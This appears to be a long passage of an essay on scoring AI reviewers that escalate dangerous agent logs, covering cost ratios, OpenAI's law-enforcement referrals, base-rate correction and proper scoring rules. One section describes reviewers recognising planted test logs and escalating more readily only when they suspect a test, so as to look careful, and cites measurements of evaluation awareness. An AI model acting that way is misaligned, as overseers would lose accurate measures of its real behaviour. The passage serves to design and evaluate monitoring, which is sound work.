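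After the shooting, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would refer the same account if it came up today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, still requires an imminent and credible risk, but adds that a user need not have stated a target, means and timing. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits. In September the province and the local school board also sued, arguing that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

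On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Its head of strategic risks policy, Brian Fishman, has since defended the earlier decision on the Tumbler Ridge account before the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, he testified that the company had not seen credible and imminent planning in the account, and that its referral process had improved since.

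At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make between 27 and 53 times as many referrals in a year as the Wall Street Journal reported. The company may well now use a much higher cost ratio, but the increase could also come from better detection, more users or more violent users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement contains no figure for an earlier quarter, no number of users or conversations, and no count of arrests or charges. The signal-detection method needs all four cells of the table of outcomes, but OpenAI has published only the sum of two, hits and false escalations.

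The number of reports alone is weak evidence of the cost ratio behind them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Far more images than violent conversations will pass any given threshold, because an image can be illegal in itself, while a violent conversation is at most evidence of what somebody may do later.

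One terrible miss also doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong. At a ratio of 19, a reviewer should pass every log with a 4% chance of danger, and one in 25 of those logs will be dangerous. Mint describes a Texas teenager who role-played shooting up his school with ChatGPT and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI didn't refer him either, and employees know of no violence by him since. Judging the policy fairly would require the outcomes of all such cases, including those that never made the news.

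The case for a high ratio rests on the size of the loss. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge and at least 25 were wounded. If an attack like that is even 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, the threshold for referral is about 0.1%. If "credible and imminent" meant "more likely than not", the implied ratio would be below 1, and a needless visit would count for more than a missed massacre. A referral can also work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged a man's threats to kill his former girlfriend, and that a referral to the FBI led to his arrest. The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows that a suspension alone may achieve little.

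Supporters of a more moderate ratio can answer that M should include only the harm that a referral would prevent. The Southport attacker had been referred three times to Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme, before he killed. If the police would stop only one attack in ten after a warning, the benefit of warning them is a tenth of what it would be if they stopped every attack. F may also include much more harm than a brief visit causes. One of the two successes that OpenAI cites is the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody, and that his lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If he is innocent, the referral was a false escalation that did him serious harm.

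Police time is limited as well. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that YouTube's head of UK public policy told the same inquiry it would be impractical to report every piece of hate speech the company removes. At a threshold of 0.1%, the borderline referrals would include 999 harmless people for each dangerous one, and officers who had visited a few hundred of these people might reasonably stop treating such referrals as urgent.

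These objections are good reasons to set the threshold above 0.1%, but they don't bring the ratio anywhere near 1. If the attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false referral was first assumed to be, the police prevent only one in ten such attacks, and a false referral is actually five times as bad as assumed, the ratio is still about 20. Whether the right figure is nearer 20 or 1,000 depends largely on what happens after a referral, which OpenAI is better placed to find out than anyone outside the company.

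### Reporting results when people disagree

People who disagree about the ratio can still agree on which reviewer is better if the developers report results across the whole disputed range. The table shows the total penalties on the 1,000 planted logs for the two reviewers in the running example, with a penalty of 1 for each false escalation. The last column shows the total penalty a reviewer of the same skill would receive if it gave calibrated probabilities and the developers applied the right threshold for each ratio.

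| Cost ratio | First reviewer (80 false, 20 missed) | Second reviewer (16 false, 61 missed) | Escalate everything | Escalate nothing | Same skill, right threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 77 | 800 | 200 | 73 |
| 4 | 160 | 260 | 800 | 800 | 160 |
| 19 | 460 | 1,175 | 800 | 3,800 | 312 |
| 50 | 1,080 | 3,066 | 800 | 10,000 | 424 |
| 99 | 2,060 | 6,055 | 800 | 19,800 | 502 |

The first reviewer beats the second whenever a missed escalation costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a false one, so a manager who favours a ratio of 5 and a colleague who favours 500 would both prefer it. But they would disagree about whether to use it at all, because above a ratio of 36 it does worse than escalating everything. If the reviewer reports a probability for each log, people who favour different ratios can apply different thresholds to the same output (see the last column) and need not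 settle the ratio before training.

A Murphy diagram draws this comparison as a graph. The horizontal axis is the escalation threshold, θ, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers every possible cost ratio. The height of the curve at each θ is the average cost per case, where a false escalation has a cost of 2θ and a missed one has a cost of 2(1 − θ). At θ = 5%, the two costs are 0.1 and 1.9, so the ratio is still 19, and the first reviewer's curve has a height of 0.046. At θ = 50%, both errors have a cost of 1, so the height is the error rate, 0.1. The curve is a straight line for a reviewer that only escalates or passes, because its decisions don't change with θ, while a reviewer that states probabilities gets a new set of decisions at each θ.

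If one curve lies below another all the way across, the choice between them doesn't depend on the cost ratio. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four services' forecasts of the chance of a solar flare the next day. The curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration lay below the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold, so any user would have done better with the American forecasts, whatever their cost ratio. When two curves cross, people need to agree only on which side of the crossing point their ratio falls.

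Medical researchers often use a decision curve, which carries the same information with the sign reversed. It plots the net benefit at each threshold, calculated as (hits − false escalations/cost ratio)/total cases. At a ratio of 19, the first reviewer's 180 hits and 80 false escalations give (180 − 80/19)/1,000, or 0.176. That is as good as catching 176 dangerous logs per 1,000 with no false escalations. Escalating everything gives 0.158, the second reviewer 0.138 and escalating nothing 0. Doctors find the unit natural, and the graph usually includes lines for treating everybody and treating nobody, which make a useless test easy to spot.

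Both graphs depend on the share of dangerous cases in the test set. On the planted logs, escalating everything starts to score better than the first reviewer at a ratio of 36. In real use, with 1 dangerous log in 1,000 and the same error rates, the ratio would have to reach 8,991.

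## How the share of dangerous cases changes the incentive

A reviewer that does well on planted logs can score worse in real use than one that never escalates, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose 100 of 100,000 real logs are dangerous, and the first reviewer still escalates 90% of the dangerous logs and 10% of the benign ones. Its 10 missed escalations add 190 to its penalty, and its 9,990 false escalations bring the total to 10,180. Never escalating would give a penalty of 1,900.

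| Policy (share of dangerous and benign logs escalated) | Penalty on 1,000 planted logs | Penalty on 100,000 real logs |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 800 | 99,900 |
| Escalate nothing | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| First reviewer (90% and 10%) | 460 | 10,180 |
| Second reviewer (69% and 2%) | 1,175 | About 2,580 |
| Same skill, best cut-off for planted logs (97% and 25%) | 312 | About 25,100 |
| Same skill, best cut-off for real logs (40% and 0.2%) | About 2,300 | About 1,380 |

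The last two rows differ only in their cut-off. Training on the planted logs with penalties of 1 for a false escalation and 19 for a missed one pushes a reviewer towards the first of these cut-offs, which in real use incurs 13 times the penalty of having no reviewer. The developers intended these penalties, but the reviewer sees one dangerous log for every four benign ones in training and one for every 999 in real use. The learned cut-off would suit real use if the penalty for a missed escalation were about 4,750 times the penalty for a false one.

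Medicine has the same problem. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often deliberately train medical models on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than clinics see. It adds that comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates generally makes no sense.

### Correcting a probability by its odds

If a reviewer states a probability of danger, developers can correct it for the real share of dangerous cases. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a log equal the odds before reading it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often contents like these appear in dangerous logs than in benign ones.

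Suppose the reviewer has learned from the planted set and gives a log a 50% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 1. Before it read the log, the odds were 200 to 800, or 1 to 4, so the log's contents must be four times as common in dangerous logs as in safe ones. In real use, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same contents raise them to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%.

In general, if π₀ is the base rate in the planted set and π is the base rate in real use,

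real odds = planted odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

In the running example, this means dividing the planted odds by about 250.

| Probability on the planted set | Probability in real use |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 92.9% | 5% |
| 99% | 28% |

The second row is a useful check because a log with no evidence either way should have the planted set's base rate before the conversion and the real base rate after it. The fifth row gives the threshold. With a cost ratio of 19, the reviewer should escalate a real log only if it would have given the same log at least a 92.9% chance of danger in the planted set. Small errors near the top of the scale therefore have large effects. If a reviewer gives 99% when it should give 90%, the real probability comes out as 28% instead of 3.5%.

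The correction also requires the real base rate, which a company may know only roughly. The threshold on the planted scale is about 80% if 1 real log in 300 is dangerous, and 97.5% if 1 in 3,000 is. At the assumed rate, reading 10,000 random logs would turn up ten dangerous ones on average, but chance alone could make the count anything from 4 to 17. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging a model's cost over a plausible range of base rates.

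### Putting the correction into the penalties

If a reviewer only escalates or passes, developers have no probability to correct, but they can adjust its penalties instead. They multiply the penalty on each dangerous planted log by π/π₀, which is 0.005, and the penalty on each benign one by (1 − π)/(1 − π₀), which is about 1.25. The penalty is then 19 × 0.005 = 0.095 for a missed escalation and about 1.25 for a false one. The threshold becomes 1.25/(1.25 + 0.095), or about 93%, which matches the table above.

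The penalty for a false escalation is now 13 times the penalty for a missed one, which looks backwards. The penalty for each miss is small because the planted set uses 200 dangerous logs to represent the one that 1,000 real logs would contain on average. With the new penalties, the first reviewer loses 20 × 0.095 + 80 × 1.249, or 101.8 points, on the planted set. Multiplying by 100 gives the 10,180 points it would lose on 100,000 real logs.

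Training on the corrected penalties may still produce a model that never escalates. A reviewer that never escalates loses only 19 points on the whole planted set, while one with the assumed skill and the best possible cut-off loses about 14. Learning to recognise danger therefore saves about five points, whereas careless escalation can lose hundreds. Where a model can state probabilities, correcting them after training avoids this problem. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting predictions after training worked better than weighting the errors during it in two image-recognition tasks.

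The weights also make precision more important for false escalations than for misses. One more false escalation among the 800 benign planted logs raises the estimated cost on 100,000 real logs by 125, while one more missed escalation raises it by only 9.5. At the best cut-off for real use, a reviewer would make about two false escalations on the planted set, but could easily make none or four by chance. Because its staff read every escalated log, the company can count false escalations in real use and needs planted logs mainly to measure misses.

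### When planted logs do not resemble real ones

Both corrections assume that only the base rate changes, which statisticians call label shift. Within each class, dangerous or benign, planted logs must look like real ones. Flores and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces much the same signs however common it is. But somebody wrote the planted logs, so they may not resemble real ones.

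The writers may make the dangerous planted logs too easy to spot. Suppose half of them contain an openly suspicious command, compared with 0.5% of benign logs. The command is 100 times as common in dangerous logs, so the corrected probability is 9% and the reviewer escalates. If real offenders are more careful and only 5% of dangerous real logs contain the command, it is only 10 times as common in dangerous logs and the probability is 1%, which is too low to escalate. The reviewer also underestimates the danger in logs without the command, where the true odds are nearly twice what it calculates. The airport study by Buser and colleagues similarly found that planted threats were easier to spot than the real items that auditors carried.

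Benign planted logs can also be too easy, and at a low base rate this does more damage. Each percentage point of benign real logs that the reviewer escalates adds 999 false escalations per 100,000 logs, which together do over half as much harm as missing every danger. If the planted logs show agents formatting documents, the reviewer might escalate only 0.2% of them. But real work also includes harmless actions that look alarming, such as an agent deleting an old database at midnight on an administrator's orders. If the reviewer escalates 2% of benign real logs, the roughly 2,000 false escalations alone do more harm than missing every danger, and the company would do better to escalate nothing.

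Wrong labels cause problems even when the logs are realistic. Suppose that 16 of the 800 logs labelled benign contain a danger that their writers overlooked. A perfect reviewer would escalate all 16, and its recorded false escalation rate would be 2%. Its calculated penalty in real use would then be 1,998, slightly worse than never escalating. Wrong labels also limit what a reviewer can learn. Even contents found in every dangerous log would appear in 2% of the logs labelled benign, so they could never seem more than 50 times as common in dangerous logs as in benign ones. The corrected probability of danger could therefore not exceed 4.8%, so the reviewer would never escalate anything.

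Sampling benign logs from real traffic helps with both problems. The sample includes the alarming but harmless work that writers fail to imagine, and only about 1 log in 1,000 would actually be dangerous. At that error rate, the highest possible corrected probability is about 50%, well above the threshold.

### When the reviewer recognises the test

A reviewer that can tell planted logs from real ones may treat them differently without any intent to deceive. If it knows that 20% of planted logs are dangerous, it should escalate them more readily. With the skill assumed here and a constant threshold of 5%, it would catch 97% of the dangerous planted logs and 40% of the dangerous real ones, but developers would see only the first figure. A reviewer that wanted to look careful could widen the gap by applying a low threshold only when it suspected a test.

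Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. On a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.76 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answered honestly.

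Models mention their suspicions of being tested less consistently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in response to real prompts, except in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). This comparison is better evidence than a low rate alone, but as the report acknowledges, a model may notice a test without saying so.

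Planted logs are harder to identify when they are rare. Suppose 1 log in 100 is planted, and a reviewer can recognise planted logs as accurately as Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. Under the equal-width bell curves, a reviewer that flagged 80% of the planted logs would also flag about 19% of the real ones, so only 4% of the logs it flagged would be planted. Rarity gives no protection in training if every log there is planted.

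A log's danger can also reveal that it is a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. In the running example, the 1,000 planted logs include 200 dangerous ones, while the 99,000 real logs include only 99. A reviewer that found an obvious danger could correctly infer that it was probably planted. Planting fewer dangerous logs would weaken this clue but make the measured hit rate less precise.

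### How people respond to rare targets

People also behave differently when danger is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that searchers often miss targets that seldom appear. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to a later account in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

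Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how the rarity of cancer affects working radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer. These six missed 12% of the cancers, while the whole group had missed 30% in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could have been chance. The laboratory readers also knew that no patient depended on them, so rarity wasn't the only difference, though Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful.

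Some of this shift follows from the threshold rule, since the same shadow on a scan is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare. Applying the previous section's signal-detection estimate to these error rates gives an implied cost ratio of about 80 in the clinic and less than 2 in the laboratory. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic even though they behaved as if each miss mattered more there. The estimate is rough because it treats them as one reader, but it suggests that they moved their cut-off much less than a constant ratio would require.

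*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' cut-offs shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was larger when searchers were told after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reinforcement learning also scores every decision, so an AI reviewer trained at the real base rate might learn to shift its cut-off in the same way, though these experiments tested only people.

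Planted targets can help people find rare ones, but only if they are of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar shapes, with extra planted targets scattered through the task. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary trials but no more of the other. False alarms stayed below 1%. Earlier attempts to help searchers with bursts of frequent targets had the side effect of raising false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

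One kind of danger can be extremely rare even when dangers as a whole are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A company that plants dangerous logs to keep its human readers alert should therefore include every kind of danger it cares about, even the rarest.

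### Common scores with a hidden threshold

Developers who don't want to choose a cost ratio often report a standard summary score instead. For several of these scores, the best escalation threshold depends on the share of dangerous cases. Taggart and colleagues criticise weather services for using these scores without asking how a forecaster trying to maximise them would behave.

Forecasters often report the hit rate together with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. They can get the best hit rate by always warning and the best false alarm ratio by almost never warning, so the two measures don't determine a warning threshold. The Australian fire weather targets described earlier are 70% for the hit rate and 40% for the false alarm ratio. Taggart and colleagues simulated well-calibrated forecasts and found that a sensible strategy at the start of the year was to warn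 when the probability exceeded about 30%. If a region waits for near certainty late in the year to bring down its false alarm ratio, people get fewer warnings for the same risk because of results from months earlier.

The first reviewer would meet those targets on the planted logs, where 80 of its 260 escalations are false, or 31%. In real use, 99% of its escalations would be false. A reviewer would need a d′ of about 3.8 to meet the targets in real use, compared with 1.7 on the planted set.

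The critical success index, described earlier, ignores correct passes, and so does F1, a score that machine-learning researchers use widely. F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

If the index is C, then F1 = 2C/(1 + C), so F1 rises with C and the same threshold maximises both. That threshold is half the highest F1 the reviewer can reach, so it can never exceed 50% and is lower for less skilful reviewers. With the skill assumed here, the highest F1 is 0.81 on the planted logs and 0.27 on real ones, so the best threshold falls from 41% to 13.5%. Taggart and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold when skill is low can conflict with good practice. A weather service may want to be more confident before it issues an unusually early warning, but early forecasts are less skilful, so the threshold that maximises the index is lower for them.

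Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate and the rate of correct passes, neither of which depends on the base rate. Peirce's skill score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, ranks reviewers in the same order. The first reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 90% both on the planted logs and in real use. But the average gives all the dangerous logs together the same weight as all the benign ones, so one dangerous log counts as much as four benign ones in the planted set and as much as 999 in real use. The threshold that maximises the score always equals the base rate, so it falls from 20% to 0.1%. The first reviewer already has the best cut-off for balanced accuracy in both settings, although in real use its expected loss is five times that of never escalating.

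Taggart and colleagues warn that a threshold near the base rate could produce so many false alarms that the public loses trust in a warning service. Such a threshold also changes as the record grows. A forecaster might start by issuing warnings when the forecast probability is above 5% and later issue them above 2%, only because the event turned out to be rarer than expected.

The extremal dependence score is meant for very rare events, and the German Weather Service has used it to evaluate short-range warnings. Its formula is

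2 ln(dangerous cases/all cases) / ln(hits/all cases) − 1.

The score doesn't include false alarms, so warning every time earns the maximum of 1. Its inventors acknowledge that the best warning threshold under this score is zero. They advise calculating it only after adjusting the forecasts so that the number of warnings equals the number of events.

The table shows the threshold that maximises each score for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56, and the loss that threshold would produce in real use with penalties of 1 and 19.

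| Score | Best threshold on planted logs | Best threshold in real use | Penalty per 100,000 real logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | About 1,750 |
| Hit rate | 0% | 0% | 99,900 |
| Critical success index, F1 | 41% | 13.5% | About 1,490 |
| Balanced accuracy, Peirce's score | 20% | 0.1% | 10,180 |
| Extremal dependence score | 0% | 0% | 99,900 |
| Penalties of 1 and 19 | 5% | 5% | About 1,380 |

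F1 comes close to the lowest cost here only because its threshold in real use happens to imply a cost ratio of about 6. At a ratio of 99, the F1 policy would cost about 7,500, compared with about 4,900 for the right threshold. The threshold that maximises accuracy is constant, but a reviewer using it would catch only 8% of the real dangers.

These scores can still describe an existing record when nobody knows how the forecaster decided what to flag. Taggart and colleagues think that was the scores' original purpose. They are less suitable as targets, because under most of them a forecaster issuing a warning can't know how large the penalty for an error will be. Taggart and colleagues propose a different score, which fixes the relative penalties for the two kinds of error in advance.

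## Scoring a stated probability of danger

A reviewer that only escalates or passes has one threshold built in, so a company has to retrain it when its cost ratio changes. If the reviewer states a probability of danger instead, the company only has to change the threshold, for example from 5% to about 2% when the ratio rises from 19 to 50. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for actuaries, describes probabilities as the most informative form of prediction.

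A probability is harder to score than a decision. Each planted log is either dangerous or benign, so the true answer for one log can't show whether a stated 6% chance of danger was right. Developers therefore need a score that, averaged over many logs, is best when the stated probabilities are honest.

### Scores that reward honest reports

Scoring a report by its distance from the truth, with a dangerous log counted as 1 and a benign log as 0, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the reviewer believes that a log has a 6% chance of danger. Its expected penalty is 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.113, if it reports 6%, but only 0.06 if it reports zero. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that under this score the best report is 0 for any belief below 50% and 1 for any belief above it. The reviewer would therefore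 report 0 for a log it believes has a 40% chance of danger, and a company with a 5% threshold would pass that log.

A score is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe, whatever that is. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. (All the scores here are penalties unless stated otherwise, so lower is better.)

Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is strictly proper. If the reviewer reports q, the penalty is (1 − q)² for a dangerous log and q² for a benign one. If it believes that the probability of danger is p, the expected penalty is

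p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reviewer can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. Reporting zero instead of 6% now raises the expected penalty by 0.0036. Buja and colleagues also check other powers of the distance and find that only the square gives a proper score.

Reporting honest probabilities isn't enough to get a good score. A reviewer that reports 20% for every planted log is perfectly calibrated, but its mean Brier score is 0.16 because it doesn't distinguish dangerous logs from the others. The first reviewer in the running example could do better by attaching a probability to each of its two decisions. Of the 260 planted logs it escalates, 69% are dangerous, and of the 740 it passes, 2.7% are. If it reported those two figures, its mean score would be 0.075. If it exaggerated them to 95% and 0%, its score would worsen to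 0.093.

Dimitriadis and colleagues split a mean score into three parts, which explain these numbers. The uncertainty of the cases adds 0.160 here, whoever the reviewer is. The reviewer's ability to separate the logs subtracts 0.085, and exaggeration adds 0.018. Developers can use the split to decide what to fix. They can correct miscalibration, such as this exaggeration, by relabelling the reports, but poor separation requires a better reviewer.

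### The logarithmic score and confident misses

The other common strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers call log loss or cross-entropy. Its penalty is −ln q for a dangerous log and −ln(1 − q) for a benign one. It differs from the Brier score most when a reviewer confidently misses a danger.

| Stated chance that a dangerous log is dangerous | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
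|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When a case is dangerous, lowering its stated probability of danger from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty and about 0.02 to the Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic score, one mistake near 0% can outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record. In the solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, the Korean Space Weather Agency has an infinite mean logarithmic score because it ruled out an outcome that then occurred. It ranked last of the four forecasters by that score but third by Brier score, with 0.184 to Trinity College Dublin's 0.193.

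Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that this score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. The infinite penalty is also a practical problem for experimenters who pay people by the score, because they can't collect it. According to the blog Decision Science News, Robert Winkler dealt with this in 1971 by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when he imposed the penalty.

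Such a cap keeps the score proper if developers replace every report below 0.1% with 0.1% before scoring it, whether the log is dangerous or benign. The score then no longer distinguishes between reports below 0.1%, which is harmless when the threshold is 5%. If developers cap only the penalty for a miss, a reviewer that estimates a 0.2% chance of danger gets a slightly better expected score by reporting zero.

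### A score for one threshold

Neither score accounts for how much worse a missed escalation is than a false one. The simplest proper score that does is the elementary score at a threshold c, which is half the value that a Murphy diagram plots at c. The developers treat a stated probability above c as an escalation and one below c as a pass. They set the penalty at c for a false escalation and 1 − c for a missed one, so c = 5% penalizes a missed escalation 19 times as much as a false one, as intended.

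The score is proper because of the threshold rule derived earlier. With penalties of c for a false escalation and 1 − c for a missed one, escalating has the lower expected penalty exactly when the probability of danger is greater than c, so an honest report always minimizes the expected penalty.

If a score penalizes only wrong decisions at a single threshold, an honest report minimizes the expected penalty, but so do many dishonest ones. At a threshold of 5%, a reviewer that believes the probability of danger is 6% can report 6%, 40% or 99% and expect the same penalty. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Developers who used only this score would get good decisions at 5%, but they would have no reason to trust the reported probabilities at other thresholds, where they had hoped to use them.

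In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) simulated a million patients, half of whom had a disease. They distorted a perfectly calibrated model by raising every risk of 30% or more and lowering every risk below 30%. At a threshold of 30%, both models have a net benefit of 0.384, because no patient's risk crosses the threshold. Their Brier scores differ, however. Zhu and colleagues halve the score, which doesn't affect rankings, and get 0.078 for the original model and 0.089 for the distorted one.

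### Every proper score as a mixture of thresholds

Suppose many managers receive the same probability for a log, and each applies a different threshold. Each manager's loss is the elementary score at their threshold. A weighted sum of these losses is a new score. It is proper because an honest report is best for every manager. If every range of thresholds has some weight, the score is also strictly proper, because any dishonest report will mislead managers whose thresholds lie between the reported probability and the honest one.

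Nearly every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form. Buja and colleagues credit the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Savage (1971) and, in its most general version, Schervish (1989). Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* gives a single method of comparing forecasters that covers both proper scores and simple choices between two actions.

Let w(c) be the weight on threshold c. If a log is dangerous and the reviewer reports q, every manager with a threshold above q passes it and loses 1 − c. If the log is benign, every manager with a threshold below q escalates it and loses c. The total penalties are

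dangerous log: ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc,
benign log: ∫ from 0 to q of c w(c) dc.

With a constant weight of 1, the integrals are (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2, which is half the Brier score, so a constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integrand becomes 1/c and the second 1/(1 − c). The integrals are then −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the logarithmic score.

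A short argument, which *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) sets out for smooth scores, shows why a proper score must have this form. Let D(q) be the penalty for a dangerous log and B(q) the penalty for a benign one. The expected penalty pD(q) + (1 − p)B(q) has its minimum at q = p, so its slope there is zero:

pD′(p) + (1 − p)B′(p) = 0, or B′(p)/p = −D′(p)/(1 − p).

Both sides of the second equation equal the weight w(p), so this one function determines both penalties, apart from constants that don't affect the best report. Developers can also use the equation to quickly test any score they invent. The plain distance fails this test because the left side is 1/p and the right side is 1/(1 − p).

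Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, find the weight function easier to interpret than other ways of describing a score. It shows which views of the relative severity of false and missed escalations a score emphasizes. The Brier score puts half its weight on thresholds above 50%, which suit people who consider a false escalation worse than a missed one. Only 5% of its weight falls on thresholds below 5%, which suit people who consider a missed escalation more than 19 times as bad as a false one. The logarithmic score has a weight of 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%, and its weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%.

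### Two errors of five points

The weights also determine how much a dishonest or mistaken report adds to the expected loss. Suppose the true probability is p and the reviewer reports q. Only managers with a threshold c between p and q make a different decision as a result. For each of them, the wrong decision adds |p − c| to the expected loss, so the total added loss is the integral of |p − c|w(c) over all c between p and q.

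A reviewer might report 1% for logs with a true 6% chance of danger and 50% for logs with a true 55% chance. The two errors add equally to the expected Brier score because both are five percentage points. But at an escalation threshold of 5%, the first error turns an escalation into a pass, while the second doesn't change the decision. A third error, at the bottom of the scale, doesn't change it either. The table shows how much each error adds to the expected penalty.

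| True chance of danger | Reported chance | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty | Extra elementary penalty at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0 |

The scores use different units, so they can only be compared within a column. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about 12 times as much as the second, which is closer to what the company wants. However, it also penalizes the third error seven times as much as the second, although neither affects a decision at the 5% threshold. The logarithmic score emphasizes extreme probabilities regardless of where the threshold is.

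The logarithmic score penalizes errors near the top of the scale more heavily than the Brier score does. This can be an advantage when developers plan to correct the probabilities for a lower base rate, because small errors near the top then have large effects. Reporting 99% when the true probability is 90% adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as reporting 59% when the true probability is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds 0.144, about nine times as much as the second.

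### Moving the weight to the intended threshold

Developers can choose the weight themselves. An elementary score puts all of it on one threshold, and the Brier score spreads it evenly, so a compromise is to pile most of it around the intended threshold and leave a little everywhere else. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring. They use weights of the form

w(c) ∝ c^(a − 1) × (1 − c)^(b − 1),

which is the shape of a beta distribution with mean a/(a + b). Setting a = b = 1 gives the Brier score. Keeping the mean fixed while raising a and b narrows the peak, and in the limit only the elementary score at the mean remains.

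For a threshold of 5%, developers might use a = 2 and b = 38. The weight then has a mean of 5%, and about 93% of it lies between 1% and 15%, compared with 14% of the Brier score's. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 6% adds 0.016 to the expected penalty, while reporting 50% when it is 55% adds less than a billionth. The score is still strictly proper, so the reviewer has no incentive to misreport, but it gives the reviewer almost no incentive to estimate high probabilities accurately.

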